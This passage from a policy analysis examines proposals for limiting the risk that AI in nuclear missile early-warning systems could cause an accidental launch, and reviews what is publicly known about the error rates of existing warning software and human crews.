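The proposed limit of 1 in 10,000,000 is somewhat arbitrary. Saltini and Pan don't derive it from anything, and they accept that even this might be "an unacceptably high risk to humanity". Earlier attempts to find a principled number had poor results. Weaver describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion, but 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Few people would defend the atomic bomb figure today.

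We can still check whether a number is reasonable. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 a year would mean 10 expected deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean 1,000. At 1 in 10,000,000, someone certain to die in such a war would face an annual risk a hundred times smaller than the railways' MEM limit of 1 in 100,000. That makes the proposed ceiling look strict, although most people think a catastrophe that kills millions at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths. These calculations don't determine a single limit, but they show that 1 in 1,000 would be far too lax.

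A bigger problem is that the calculation is much less precise than the limit. Suppose each of the four failure rates in the table could be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 810,000,000. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, but the result would still be uncertain by a factor of about nine each way. An event tree might therefore be enough to identify a system that is a thousand times too dangerous, but not to distinguish 1 in 10,000,000 from 1 in 5,000,000. Experience can't confirm the lower rate either, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

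### What if the old system fails too?

A limit on risk that covers every technology also covers the legacy system, and nobody has shown publicly that the legacy system meets it. If it fails to, a government still can't switch off its missile warning while it builds something safer.

The United States let old warhead designs stay in service after it adopted new safety criteria. Sandia's engineers developed a new safety architecture to meet the Walske criteria, but by 1990, more than two decades after the criteria appeared, only half the weapons in the stockpile had it, according to Weaver. The Department of the Air Force likewise does not require changes to existing systems just to meet newer safety criteria, but a system modified for another reason must meet the current criteria or get a formal exception.

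If governments did the same with missile warning, the ceiling could keep the more dangerous system in use. Suppose the legacy system carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a version with AI would cut this to 1 in 1,000,000. If that were still ten times the ceiling, a strict regulator would reject the new version and leave the exempt legacy system running. Over 20 years, the country would face a risk of about 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50,000.

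Saltini and Pan partly address this problem by not calling for a ban on AI when a system exceeds the limit. Designers would either remove the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards around them, and could keep the uses that help. Saltini took a harder line in an earlier report for the European Leadership Network, calling for a moratorium on high-risk uses of AI until states agreed on how to assess them. A moratorium would block even those high-risk uses that would have replaced something worse.

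The 2024 proposal also sets a relative goal, that AI "should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use". Saltini and Pan present the numerical ceiling as a way to make this goal measurable, but the two can conflict. If the legacy system's risk were 1 in 100,000,000 a year, AI could raise it fivefold and still stay under the ceiling. In the previous example, AI would meet the goal but miss the ceiling. Saltini and Pan don't explain which should take priority. It would probably be most sensible to reject any change that raises the risk, accept changes that lower it, and require the government to keep reducing the risk while it is above the ceiling. That would avoid the perverse result, but the ceiling would then be a target for the whole programme and no longer a test that each new piece of software must pass.

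### The other kind of error

A ceiling on accidental launches doesn't cover missed attacks, so a system that reported almost nothing could meet it. Weapon designers call this the "always/never" problem, because a bomb must always work when ordered and never otherwise. Weaver recounts that when Sandia's engineers wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that the switch might fail and make the warhead a dud. A fixed standard for missile warning would therefore need a second limit, on missed events, and some designs might not be able to meet both.

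### If nobody can calculate the risk

Saltini and Pan concede that countries "may well discover" that they cannot confidently quantify the risk. They also note that the method is poorly suited to human and organisational failures. This is a serious weakness for missile warning, where two of the four safeguards in the table are people. Data on equipment is also scarce. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that early warning systems have fortunately had few failures to learn from, so engineers would have to simulate them.

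Better tests could fill some of the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, which sets no numerical limit itself, suggests testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests could produce a realistic failure rate for crews, but nobody can run a similar trial on a president who believes that missiles are on their way.

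Warhead engineers had a similar problem. Wolfgang explains that directly proving a safety device fails less than once in a million times would require testing more parts than anyone would ever build. The engineers instead combined separate safeguards that each needed to fail less than once in a thousand times, and chose ones whose behaviour they could predict from physics. For example, they gave the weapon a vital part that melts in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can destroy the barriers around it. Laboratory tests can confirm which part melts first. Neither a crew's judgement nor a neural network's output is nearly as predictable, so the success of the Walske criteria is only weak evidence that a similar limit would work for missile warning.

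Saltini and Pan argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That may be true, but it wouldn't help a buyer decide whether to accept a particular detector. The buyer could still apply fixed rules that need no estimate of the total risk. For weapon systems, the Department of the Air Force already requires that no single component failure and no two independent human errors result in the authorization or launch of a nuclear weapon. A similar rule for warning systems could require that no single software fault be able to produce both an infrared report and a radar report of the same attack. Engineers could check that from the design, without knowing how often the fault occurs.

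## The case for judging the task, not the error rate

Some analysts think AI in missile warning should be judged by what job the software would do and what would follow if it got the job wrong. This is much like the case for banning single points of failure, which does not depend on an error rate. An error rate of 0.1 percent might be harmless in a program that schedules repairs but intolerable in one that tells a president that an attack has begun.

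Herbert Lin's 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sets out this position in detail. Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford, starts from the point that machine learning is just another way to program a computer, so it could be used anywhere in a nuclear force that computers already are. Nobody minds if the officers who write reports use auto-complete. But Lin calls using AI to decide whether to launch "absurd on the face of it" and adds that no one has seriously proposed it. Missile warning lies somewhere between these two uses.

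### Six conditions and three jobs

Lin holds that a use of AI in a nuclear force is less risky if it meets one or more of six conditions:

- The stakes are low, as when software predicts which parts will soon wear out.
- Companies are already pursuing the same application or a similar one, so the military can borrow their experience and their measures of success.
- People have time to review the output before they act on it.
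- Testers can check the output against a clear ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what really happened.
- Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system and carry on competently if it fails.
- Some safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI can limit the damage from its worst failures.

Lin doesn't grade individual missile-warning jobs. The table shows one way to apply his conditions to three of them.

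| Condition | Removing false tracks | Fusing all sensors into one attack assessment | Judging intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Partly, since a wrong rejection could hide a missile | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes, spam filters | Partly, driverless cars combine several sensors | Weak |
| Time for review | Only if the crew still sees rejected tracks | Minutes | Days before a crisis, minutes during an attack |
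| Ground truth | Yes, for routine launches | Not for a nuclear attack | Rarely, and often years later |
| Separable | Yes, if the crew can switch the filter off | Only if crews keep the separate sensor reports | Yes, if leaders keep their own advisers |
| Independent remedy | Another sensor may pick up the missile | The leader can wait, if the war plan allows it | The leader can wait, if the war plan allows it |

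The false-track filter does best, but its grade depends on whether it hides the tracks it rejects or only labels them. The risk differs between the two cases even though the software and its error rate are the same, which is good evidence for Lin's approach.

Attack assessment is harder to classify. Lin thinks AI may well help combine regional sensor data that could signal an air attack. He is much more worried about an AI that integrates every early-warning sensor to decide whether an attack is under way, and thinks such a system would almost certainly have mistaken a 1979 training tape for a real attack. The two tasks use similar techniques, but the second leaves commanders with fewer outside sources to check the answer against. The fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants falls between them.

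Lin considers subjective tasks "such as determining intent" to be inherently risky and less suited to AI. Crews might count whether a missile will land in North America as a question of intent, but the answer depends on its trajectory, and software can be scored on that. No sensor records whether the government that fired it meant to start a war, send a signal or run a test that went astray. Historians may settle a few such cases decades later, but that won't give testers a usable test set. This makes the other two standards hard to apply. Without known answers, nobody can show that software errs less than analysts do, and testers can't measure the failure rate that a fixed limit requires.

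### No common scale

Lin calls his conditions "incommensurate", meaning no single unit measures them all. For example, it isn't obvious how many extra minutes of review would make up for a missing ground truth. He therefore asks policymakers to consider the conditions together. The more of them an application meets, the more likely it is to make sense.

Counting how many conditions a program meets is a sensible way to start a discussion, but using the count as a rule has problems. It gives each condition the same weight, which is itself a kind of scale, and probably a bad one. An attack-assessment program might arguably meet half the list because it has a commercial counterpart, an off switch and plenty of ordinary launches to test it on, even though its mistakes could start a war and its users would have only minutes to spot them.

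The list also sets no minimum standard, so Lin's conditions can rank one design above another, but a buyer still has to decide which designs are good enough. His own example is an AI that launches intercontinental missiles. It would be less dangerous if someone could disable the missiles after an accidental launch, but he stresses that this doesn't mean anyone should build it. A stricter version of the list could make some conditions compulsory, for instance by requiring a ground truth and an independent remedy for any job whose errors could reach a president. This would make the approach less flexible, but it would let a buyer reject a system that didn't meet the compulsory conditions.

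### How launch on warning changes the cost of an error

Lin also argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command without considering the country's nuclear posture, by which he means its forces, doctrine, priorities and command arrangements. His main example is launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them on the ground. A false report could start a nuclear war in a country that plans to do this, but might cause only an alert in one that plans to wait for the first explosion. Higgins (2025) writes in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that launch on warning could leave American leaders less than 20 minutes to decide.

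Posture even affects where to set a detector's threshold. At a threshold of 3, the invented detector from the first section misses 2.3 percent of missiles and raises 1,350 false alarms per million background signals. Suppose 3 is the best compromise for a country that can wait. If a new war plan made each false alarm 100 times as harmful compared with a miss, the threshold with the lowest expected harm would rise by ln(100)/5, or about 0.9, where 5 is the gap between the average scores of missiles and background signals. The detector would then miss 14 percent of missiles and raise only 44 false alarms per million background signals.

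Testing the detector can't show which threshold is right, because that depends on the war plan. It isn't obvious whether launch on warning calls for a higher or lower threshold. It makes false alarms more harmful, but it also makes misses more harmful, since missiles that depend on warning may be lost without it. If both harms grew by the same factor, the threshold would stay at 3.

Lin points out that a country could reduce the danger without changing its software by giving up the forces that a first strike could destroy, above all missiles in silos. It would then have no need to launch in a hurry. He takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Congress has moved in the opposite direction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lawmakers had barred the Air Force every year since fiscal 2017 from deploying fewer than 400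 intercontinental missiles, and the defence act signed in December 2025 made that minimum permanent. The law keeps in place the weapons that create the pressure to launch early, though it doesn't oblige a president to launch on warning, and submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after an attack.

Supporters of a fixed limit can accept nearly all of this. In the event tree from the previous section, posture changes the row for the leader's restraint. If a plan to wait cut the chance of launching on a false warning from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the total risk would fall from 1 in 10,000,000 a year to 1 in 1,000,000,000 with the same detector and crew. So the posture argument is a good reason not to judge a detector by its error rate alone, but a weak reason to avoid putting a number on the whole system's risk.

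### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly followed the task-based approach by reserving certain jobs for people. Nearly all their promises concern the decision to launch. The main exception is the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

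The word "informing" matters because warning is a large part of what would inform a president. Peter Hays of George Washington University (not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instructions) notes in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the same review counts "detection, warning, and attack characterization" among the five functions of nuclear command and control. Hays also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025, after the administration that wrote it had left office. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

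The 2022 wording most naturally reads as covering warning assessment, but Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information. The promise also doesn't define which actions are critical or what the human must do. Lin imagines software that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation for the national leader, with no people involved. The leader still makes the decision, but knows only what the software has provided. That would satisfy a promise about the launch decision alone, but it's unclear whether it would satisfy the 2022 wording. The institute's later paper, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (SIPRI, 2025), also finds little clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control".

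The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower. It covers human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but not anything that leads up to that decision.

American law is narrower still. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly act that sets U.S. defence policy, made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which applies after the president has decided, whereas warning comes before. The section does mention early warning networks, but as a place where AI could strengthen security. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, reads it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final say over nuclear use.

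The next year's act seems to have added no new rule on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither the Federation of American Scientists' overview nor the Institute for Law & AI's list of notable AI provisions includes one.

The fiscal 2027 bill may go further on launch decisions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The prohibition again does not cover warning. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee.

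A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to covering warning. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require realistic tests, override procedures, fallback plans and a senior official's written approval before the Pentagon could deploy a "high-consequence" use of AI. The bill's definition of that term mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. But its list of uses that automatically qualify includes nuclear targeting and launch and omits warning, so the secretary of defense would have to add it.

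In October 2024 the Biden administration barred any AI system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, as PBS reported in *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise*. President Trump rescinded the underlying memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026, which appears to include this ban. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but the classified annex it ordered may.

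The clearest promises therefore rule out a use of AI that, according to Lin, nobody has seriously proposed. They contain much less about attack assessment, which buyers are already asking companies to improve with AI.

### The human has an error rate too

Supporters of the relative standard and of a fixed limit both reply that a rule about roles doesn't measure how often the system fails. Two countries could both require a crew to confirm every warning. If one crew let through 1 in 100 false threats and the other let through half, the second country would pass fifty times as many up the chain under the same rule. They add that banning AI from a role leaves it to people and older software, which may make more mistakes.

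Human control of the last step may not be enough either, as Saltini and Pan argue. Higgins shares their worry, partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He wants leaders to be able to check the AI against independent sources, and he wants the warning system to keep working without the AI. Like Lin's conditions, these apply to the design, but testers could measure whether they work.

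Lin's case for keeping a person involved doesn't depend on accuracy. He thinks decisions about nuclear weapons call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war probably shouldn't make them. A true warning still leaves open whether to retaliate, so even a perfect detector would not remove the need for a person. This argument is strong for the launch decision but much weaker for missile warning, where the task is to distinguish signals such as a rocket plume and sunlight on a cloud, and mercy doesn't help with that.

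Lin also doubts that countries could enforce limits on one another's AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise that code. He therefore expects countries to rely on restraint in their own systems. Any international ceiling on the risk of accidental launch would face the same difficulty if it depended on how each country's software behaved.

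The task-based position is most convincing on intent, where nobody can measure an error rate. For false tracks, it mainly helps to decide how to install the filter. Whether to trust the filter at all still depends on how many real missiles it discards. The disagreement has the most practical effect on attack assessment. Lin's conditions give good reasons for caution there, but a government that leaves the job to its crews is relying on them to do it well, and it would need their record to know whether they do.

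## How well the error rates of existing warning systems are known

Anyone comparing new warning software with the old, or filling in an event tree, needs to know how often the existing system errs. A usable error rate requires a fixed definition of an error, a count of errors, a count of the opportunities for error (or at least the length of the period), and a reliable way to find out what happened in each case. A buyer can conclude almost nothing from two missed launches without knowing the total number of launches, say ten thousand, and someone must have confirmed by other means that all of them took place.

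False reports are easier to identify than missed launches. No missile arrives after a false report, so the crew usually learns within the hour that it was false. A missed launch leaves no trace in the warning system, and testers learn of it only from a radar, an intelligence report or the country that fired the missile. A launch that every source missed is never counted, so measured miss rates tend to be too low.

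No public figure for American missile warning meets all four requirements.

### What the Pentagon's testers have published

The main official evidence comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently judges whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. The office has reported on the SBIRS infrared satellites and their ground software several times since 2012.

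From 27 September to 11 October 2012, Air Force testers examined the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit, working with the older satellites and the ground system. DOT&E concluded that the system was effective. It detected and reported every missile event, real and simulated, in these tests and an earlier round in the summer. The new satellite's scanning sensor was "at least as capable as legacy DSP sensors" and scanned each location twice as often, which gave analysts more data to identify the type of missile.

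This verdict is relative and favourable, but DOT&E did not publish the number of missile events, so outsiders can't work out how low a miss rate the perfect detection record implies. If the testers had 150 real launches, about ten a day, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. With only 30 launches, the limit would be 10 percent. DOT&E also gave no figure for false reports, so the perfect record might be partly due to a low detection threshold.

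DOT&E repeated these findings almost word for word in its 2013 report, a year later, and still gave no error rates. It added that the Air Force had run a second trial period from 15 April to 17 May 2013 and accepted the system on the last day, and that Strategic Command had certified the satellite for attack warning that August.

The 2016 test of Block 10, the first ground software to process data from all the satellite types together, had the most promising design. According to DOT&E, the Air Force tested Block 10 from 12 June to 30 August while the old ground system kept running, using real events, simulated sensor data and playbacks of recorded events. When two systems process the same launches, any disagreement between them reveals an error by one or the other, and how busy the period was doesn't bias the comparison. But both ground systems relied on the same satellites, so both would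 have missed a missile too faint for the satellites to detect. The test may have produced the baseline that the relative standard needs, but DOT&E kept the performance results classified and said publicly only that the tests had found cybersecurity problems.

The next software release, Block 20, went through its main test from 8 April to 12 July 2019. DOT&E wrote that the initial data showed it "performed well", although it missed the required thresholds on some measures. The public report leaves out which measures and by how much, so readers can't tell whether the shortfall was in detection or in something quite different, such as message speed. The Air Force also couldn't simulate some current threats during the test, and DOT&E expected this to limit what it could conclude about them. Air Force testers finished their classified report on 28 August, and the Air Force accepted the software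 the next day, before DOT&E had finished its own assessment.

That decision may have been sensible, since Block 20 could have missed its targets and still been much better than Block 10. But it shows that acceptance doesn't prove a warning system met its own requirements. Given the 2019 case, FORGE's acceptance in September 2025 isn't enough to show that its error rates are satisfactory.

The latest public information is even more limited. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers a new mobile ground station for SBIRS, which the Space Force finished testing in December 2024 and accepted in April 2025. The assessment of its performance is entirely classified, and the only public recommendation is that the Space Force follow those in the classified report. The annual report has no entry for FORGE or the next generation of infrared satellites. FORGE was accepted only a week before the fiscal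 year ended, so a later report may cover it, and the Space Force may well have tested it thoroughly without DOT&E. Still, no independent test has been published of the FORGE software, which the Space Force describes as more accurate than its predecessor.

### Six conferences in seven years

Researchers have to go back to the Cold War for yearly counts of anything resembling a false alarm. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, printed NORAD's figures for the conferences that followed ambiguous or threatening data. Duty officers held a missile display conference to work out what a signal was. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior leaders such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

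| Year | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and wrote that they occurred "6 times over 6 years", or once a year. The table covers seven years, so the average is about 0.86 a year.

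Even if all six conferences were errors of the same kind, they would give only a rough estimate of the rate. Rare, independent events are usually modelled with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given expected number. Six or more conferences would occur only 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number were 2.2, and six or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were 13.1. The 95 percent interval for the expected number over the seven years is therefore about 2.2 to 13.1, or between one every three years and almost two a year. A new system that halved the true rate could easily look no better than the old one.

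The model also assumes a constant rate, which seems doubtful because all six conferences fell between 1978 and 1980. If six events were scattered at random over seven years, the chance that they would all fall within three consecutive years is about 3 percent.

Marsh gives a reason for the change that has little to do with better detection. By 1985, if a sensor site did not confirm an apparent attack, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault at headquarters before calling senior leaders together. False data that led to a conference in 1980 might therefore not have led to one in 1983. The number of display conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Because of these other causes, it is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether the error rate changed.

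### What the six conferences were

The causes of four of the six are known from a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report.
- On 9 November 1979 someone accidentally fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers.
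- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected impact area of one looked threatening.
- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications computer filled in random numbers of attacking missiles.

These are four different kinds of failure. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected missile launches, and the mistake was about where one of the missiles was going. Better software for recognising rocket plumes would not have prevented the simulated-data incident or the chip failure. An average over all four is therefore a poor guide to what a new detector would improve. Marsh also writes that in every case the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch. That is hard to reconcile with the Senate account, in which the Mount Hebo radar itself produced the false report and the March missiles were real.

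The number of conferences doesn't show how close anyone came to believing in an attack. The alarms of October 1979 and 3 June 1980 each count as one conference, but the first was more frightening. In June 1980, all the command posts had already decided that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In October 1979, Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, took a call about the alarm at four in the morning. He later described the experience as "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

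On 6 June 1980, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the chip fault, its system again indicated a Soviet attack. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. Some bomber crews started their engines, but this time officers resolved the matter without a threat assessment conference, so the incident doesn't count. A count of false warnings that reached the bomber force would include it, but a count of separate causes would not, since the same chip caused both warnings.

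The largest gap concerns false data from the equipment itself. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of how often a computer or communications device sent false information. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that it happened two or three times a year, which would be more than twice the rate of threat assessment conferences from all causes.

### How far apart estimates can be

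Marsh used the figure of one false alarm a year to estimate the risk of accidental war. If the United States required both infrared and radar evidence before launching, two false alarms would have to overlap. Assuming independent false alarms, Marsh calculated that two would fall within 27 minutes of each other about once in 19,467 years. This waiting time is inversely proportional to the square of the false-alarm rate, so it would range from about 5,600 to 200,000 years across the interval for the six conferences. That range still assumes that the alarms are independent.

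Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) drew a far more alarming conclusion from NORAD's data. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, they estimated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning in such a crisis, so their result doesn't directly contradict Marsh's. But Marsh objected that Sennott and Crissey, in earlier work, had counted display conferences on possible threats as false alarms. The table lists 999 of those conferences and only six threat assessment conferences, so the choice of which type to count can change the starting figure by a factor of more than 160.

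Outsiders cannot repeat even this exercise for the present day. Hayes, writing in July 2026, found no current public data like Marsh's table showing how many events crews detect and dismiss each day. The most recent substitute, the Space Force's figure of about 1,200 false alarms per real event, refers to tracks on a screen, not warnings sent to commanders.

An annual total of errors would no longer be enough anyway, because the number of launches varies so much. Hayes contrasts the six to twenty missiles of an uneventful shift with recent wars in which hundreds may fly in a day. If crews mistakenly reported a regional threat once per thousand launches, they would make a few such mistakes in a quiet year and perhaps dozens in a year of heavy fighting, even though their error rate hadn't changed. A fair comparison between old and new software would have to divide errors by the number of launches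 of similar kinds. False reports caused by sunlight or faulty equipment would need a different denominator, such as hours of operation, because they don't depend on how many missiles are flying.

### The attack that nobody has observed

There has never been a large nuclear attack on the United States from which to measure a miss rate. Records of ordinary launches and of regional salvos in recent wars help only if sensors and crews would perform about as well in such an attack. They may perform worse, because an attacker would try to surprise them and might jam or destroy some of their equipment. In its 2011 instruction, Strategic Command planned for "graceful performance degradation" as conditions become more hostile.

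A warning system is probably less likely to miss a large attack completely than to miss a single missile, because hundreds of rocket plumes are harder to overlook than one. The more realistic danger is that the system reports the attack late, counts only some of the missiles or gets their targets wrong. A single miss rate doesn't measure these errors. After the 1980 incidents, Hart and Goldwater also asked whether controllers, who had been good at recognising bad data, could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of a false one.

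Testers can only approach these questions through simulation. They script the simulated attack, so they know what the system should report, and they can run it as often as they like. But they are measuring the system's response to their own model of an attack. If that model leaves out a new missile or an unexpected tactic, even a thousand successful runs will not show whether the system can handle it.

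DOT&E's 2026 report also covers the American missile defence network, which uses some of the same early-warning radars, and describes such gaps in that network's tests. DOT&E writes that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the United States is building targets and computer models to represent them, a problem it has noted since fiscal 2021. The tests have also used a limited range of attack sizes and countermeasures. These findings make it unlikely that anyone has tested warning against the full range of attacks it might face, though they don't give an error rate for the infrared satellites.

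### A baseline that keeps moving

Even a well-measured error rate can go out of date when the software changes. The Air Force accepted Block 10 in December 2016 and replaced it with Block 20 in August 2019. Block 20 changed how the software suppressed background clutter so that it could detect dimmer targets. Such a change can alter the rates of both misses and false alarms, so Block 10's error rates may not hold for Block 20.

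Thirty-two months is long enough to measure the rate of common errors but far too short for rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old software caused one serious false report a year and its replacement caused one every two years. Over 32 months each, the old version would produce 2.7 false reports on average and the new one 1.3. About a third of the time, the new version would record at least as many as the old one. Both would probably be retired before there was enough evidence to tell them apart.

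The baseline also depends on which old system someone chooses. A buyer assessing an upgrade to FORGE could compare it with last year's FORGE, with Block 20, or with the Defense Support Program satellites and their software. Many of the published figures are for equipment that no longer exists. The Mount Hebo incident, for instance, is evidence about a 1970s radar and its software, but provides little evidence about the radars that do its job now.

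Running every version on the same library of recorded launches would make the versions comparable, but the recordings become outdated. Data from an old satellite can't show how any version would handle the fainter signals that a new satellite picks up.

### Russia and China

Public knowledge of American warning comes largely from a Senate inquiry, an unclassified thesis, the Pentagon's public test summaries and documents released under freedom-of-information law. Neither Russia nor China appears to have published a comparable table of alerts or a test report on its warning satellites. The best-known Soviet false alarm, which Petrov judged false in 1983, is a single case, so it shows that the system could fail but not how often it did.

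Researchers have therefore had to fill the gaps with assumptions. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how a false alarm in either the American or Russian system could lead to war. They estimated the false alarm rate from public information on warning systems and past near misses. RAND imagined a scenario in which falling oil and gas prices left Russia struggling to maintain its radars and satellites. The scenario is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence of how often Russian warning fails.

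American figures can't substitute for the missing Russian and Chinese ones, because those countries have different satellites, software, procedures and thresholds, and each may balance missed events against false reports differently. This matters for the relative standard because a false alarm in any nuclear-armed state could start a war. If a Russian official said that new software errs less than the old, foreign governments couldn't judge the claim without knowing the old system's error rate. Hayes hopes that nuclear-armed states will begin to share their warning procedures with one another. They would then at least know what the others count as an error, but still not how often errors happen.

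### What the classified record may contain

Defenders of the current system can fairly reply that the military may have much more data on error rates than it publishes. It has good reasons for keeping the details secret, because an adversary who knew which missiles the satellites tended to miss could exploit the weakness. Insiders also have much better data to work with, since real missiles fly every day and other sensors can confirm most of them. In its instruction, Strategic Command requires regular evaluations of regional warning and asks units to explain misidentified missiles in their daily reports. In 2019 DOT&E referred to a "wealth of data" from the Block 20 test alone.

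The Space Force therefore likely has good figures for how often it misses common types of missile and how many false reports it sends in peacetime. A buyer with the right clearance could probably apply a relative test to these tasks.

Access to classified information doesn't guarantee good data. Hart and Goldwater's inquiry, which produced both a classified and a public version, found that no one had recorded equipment-generated false data before June 1980. Modern record-keeping is surely better, but it has gaps too. Patriot air-defence batteries have fought in Ukraine, yet DOT&E reported in 2026 that it had no access to the Army's data for judging how well Patriot performs. Across weapons of all kinds, DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations it reported on in fiscal 2025. No observations of a large nuclear attack exist, even in classified records.

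Outsiders can reasonably conclude that SBIRS detected missiles well in the conditions its testers tried, and that its first geosynchronous satellite was no worse than the older ones. They can't determine its miss rate or false-report rate, or whether FORGE has improved either. The secrecy itself doesn't suggest that the figures are bad, since a government would have reason to hide the weak points of even an excellent system.

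Some of the missing numbers could probably be published safely. NORAD released its conference counts in the early 1980s, at a tense point in the Cold War, and an adversary would learn much less from a yearly total of false reports than from a list of the missiles that are hard for the satellites to detect. A total on its own would have all the problems of Marsh's table, but publishing it with the definition of a false report, the number of launches and the software version would give the public its first real baseline.

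## How well the error rates of human analysts and crews are known

A crew, like software, can dismiss a real launch or report a false one. Anyone who says an AI beats the crew needs the crew's rates for both errors, measured on the kinds of events and at the workload the AI would face.

According to DOT&E, testers in the 2019 SBIRS test collected data on the system from real events and accredited simulations, but evaluated operator training and human factors with questionnaires, observations and interviews. These methods can reveal a confusing screen or a training course that is too short, but not what share of false tracks an analyst would accept. The test included the users who receive the warnings, so the classified report may well contain scores for crew and software working together. Such scores would help a buyer who is replacing the whole system, but they wouldn't separate the crew's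 errors from the software's, which matters if the buyer is replacing only one of them.

Marsh's old table of NORAD conferences comes a little closer to a human error rate, since it suggests that duty officers dismissed nearly all the possible threats they discussed. But no attack took place in the years it covers, so dismissing every threat would have been correct, and the figures can't show how often the officers would have dismissed a real attack.

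### Watching for rare signals

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how people perform on long watches. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and respond whenever it took a double step. The share of double steps they caught fell by about 10 to 15 percent within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch.

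People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 image in 100 did, they missed about 30 percent. Later experiments suggested that most of the increase came from a change of threshold, because people who rarely see a target become quicker to answer "no".

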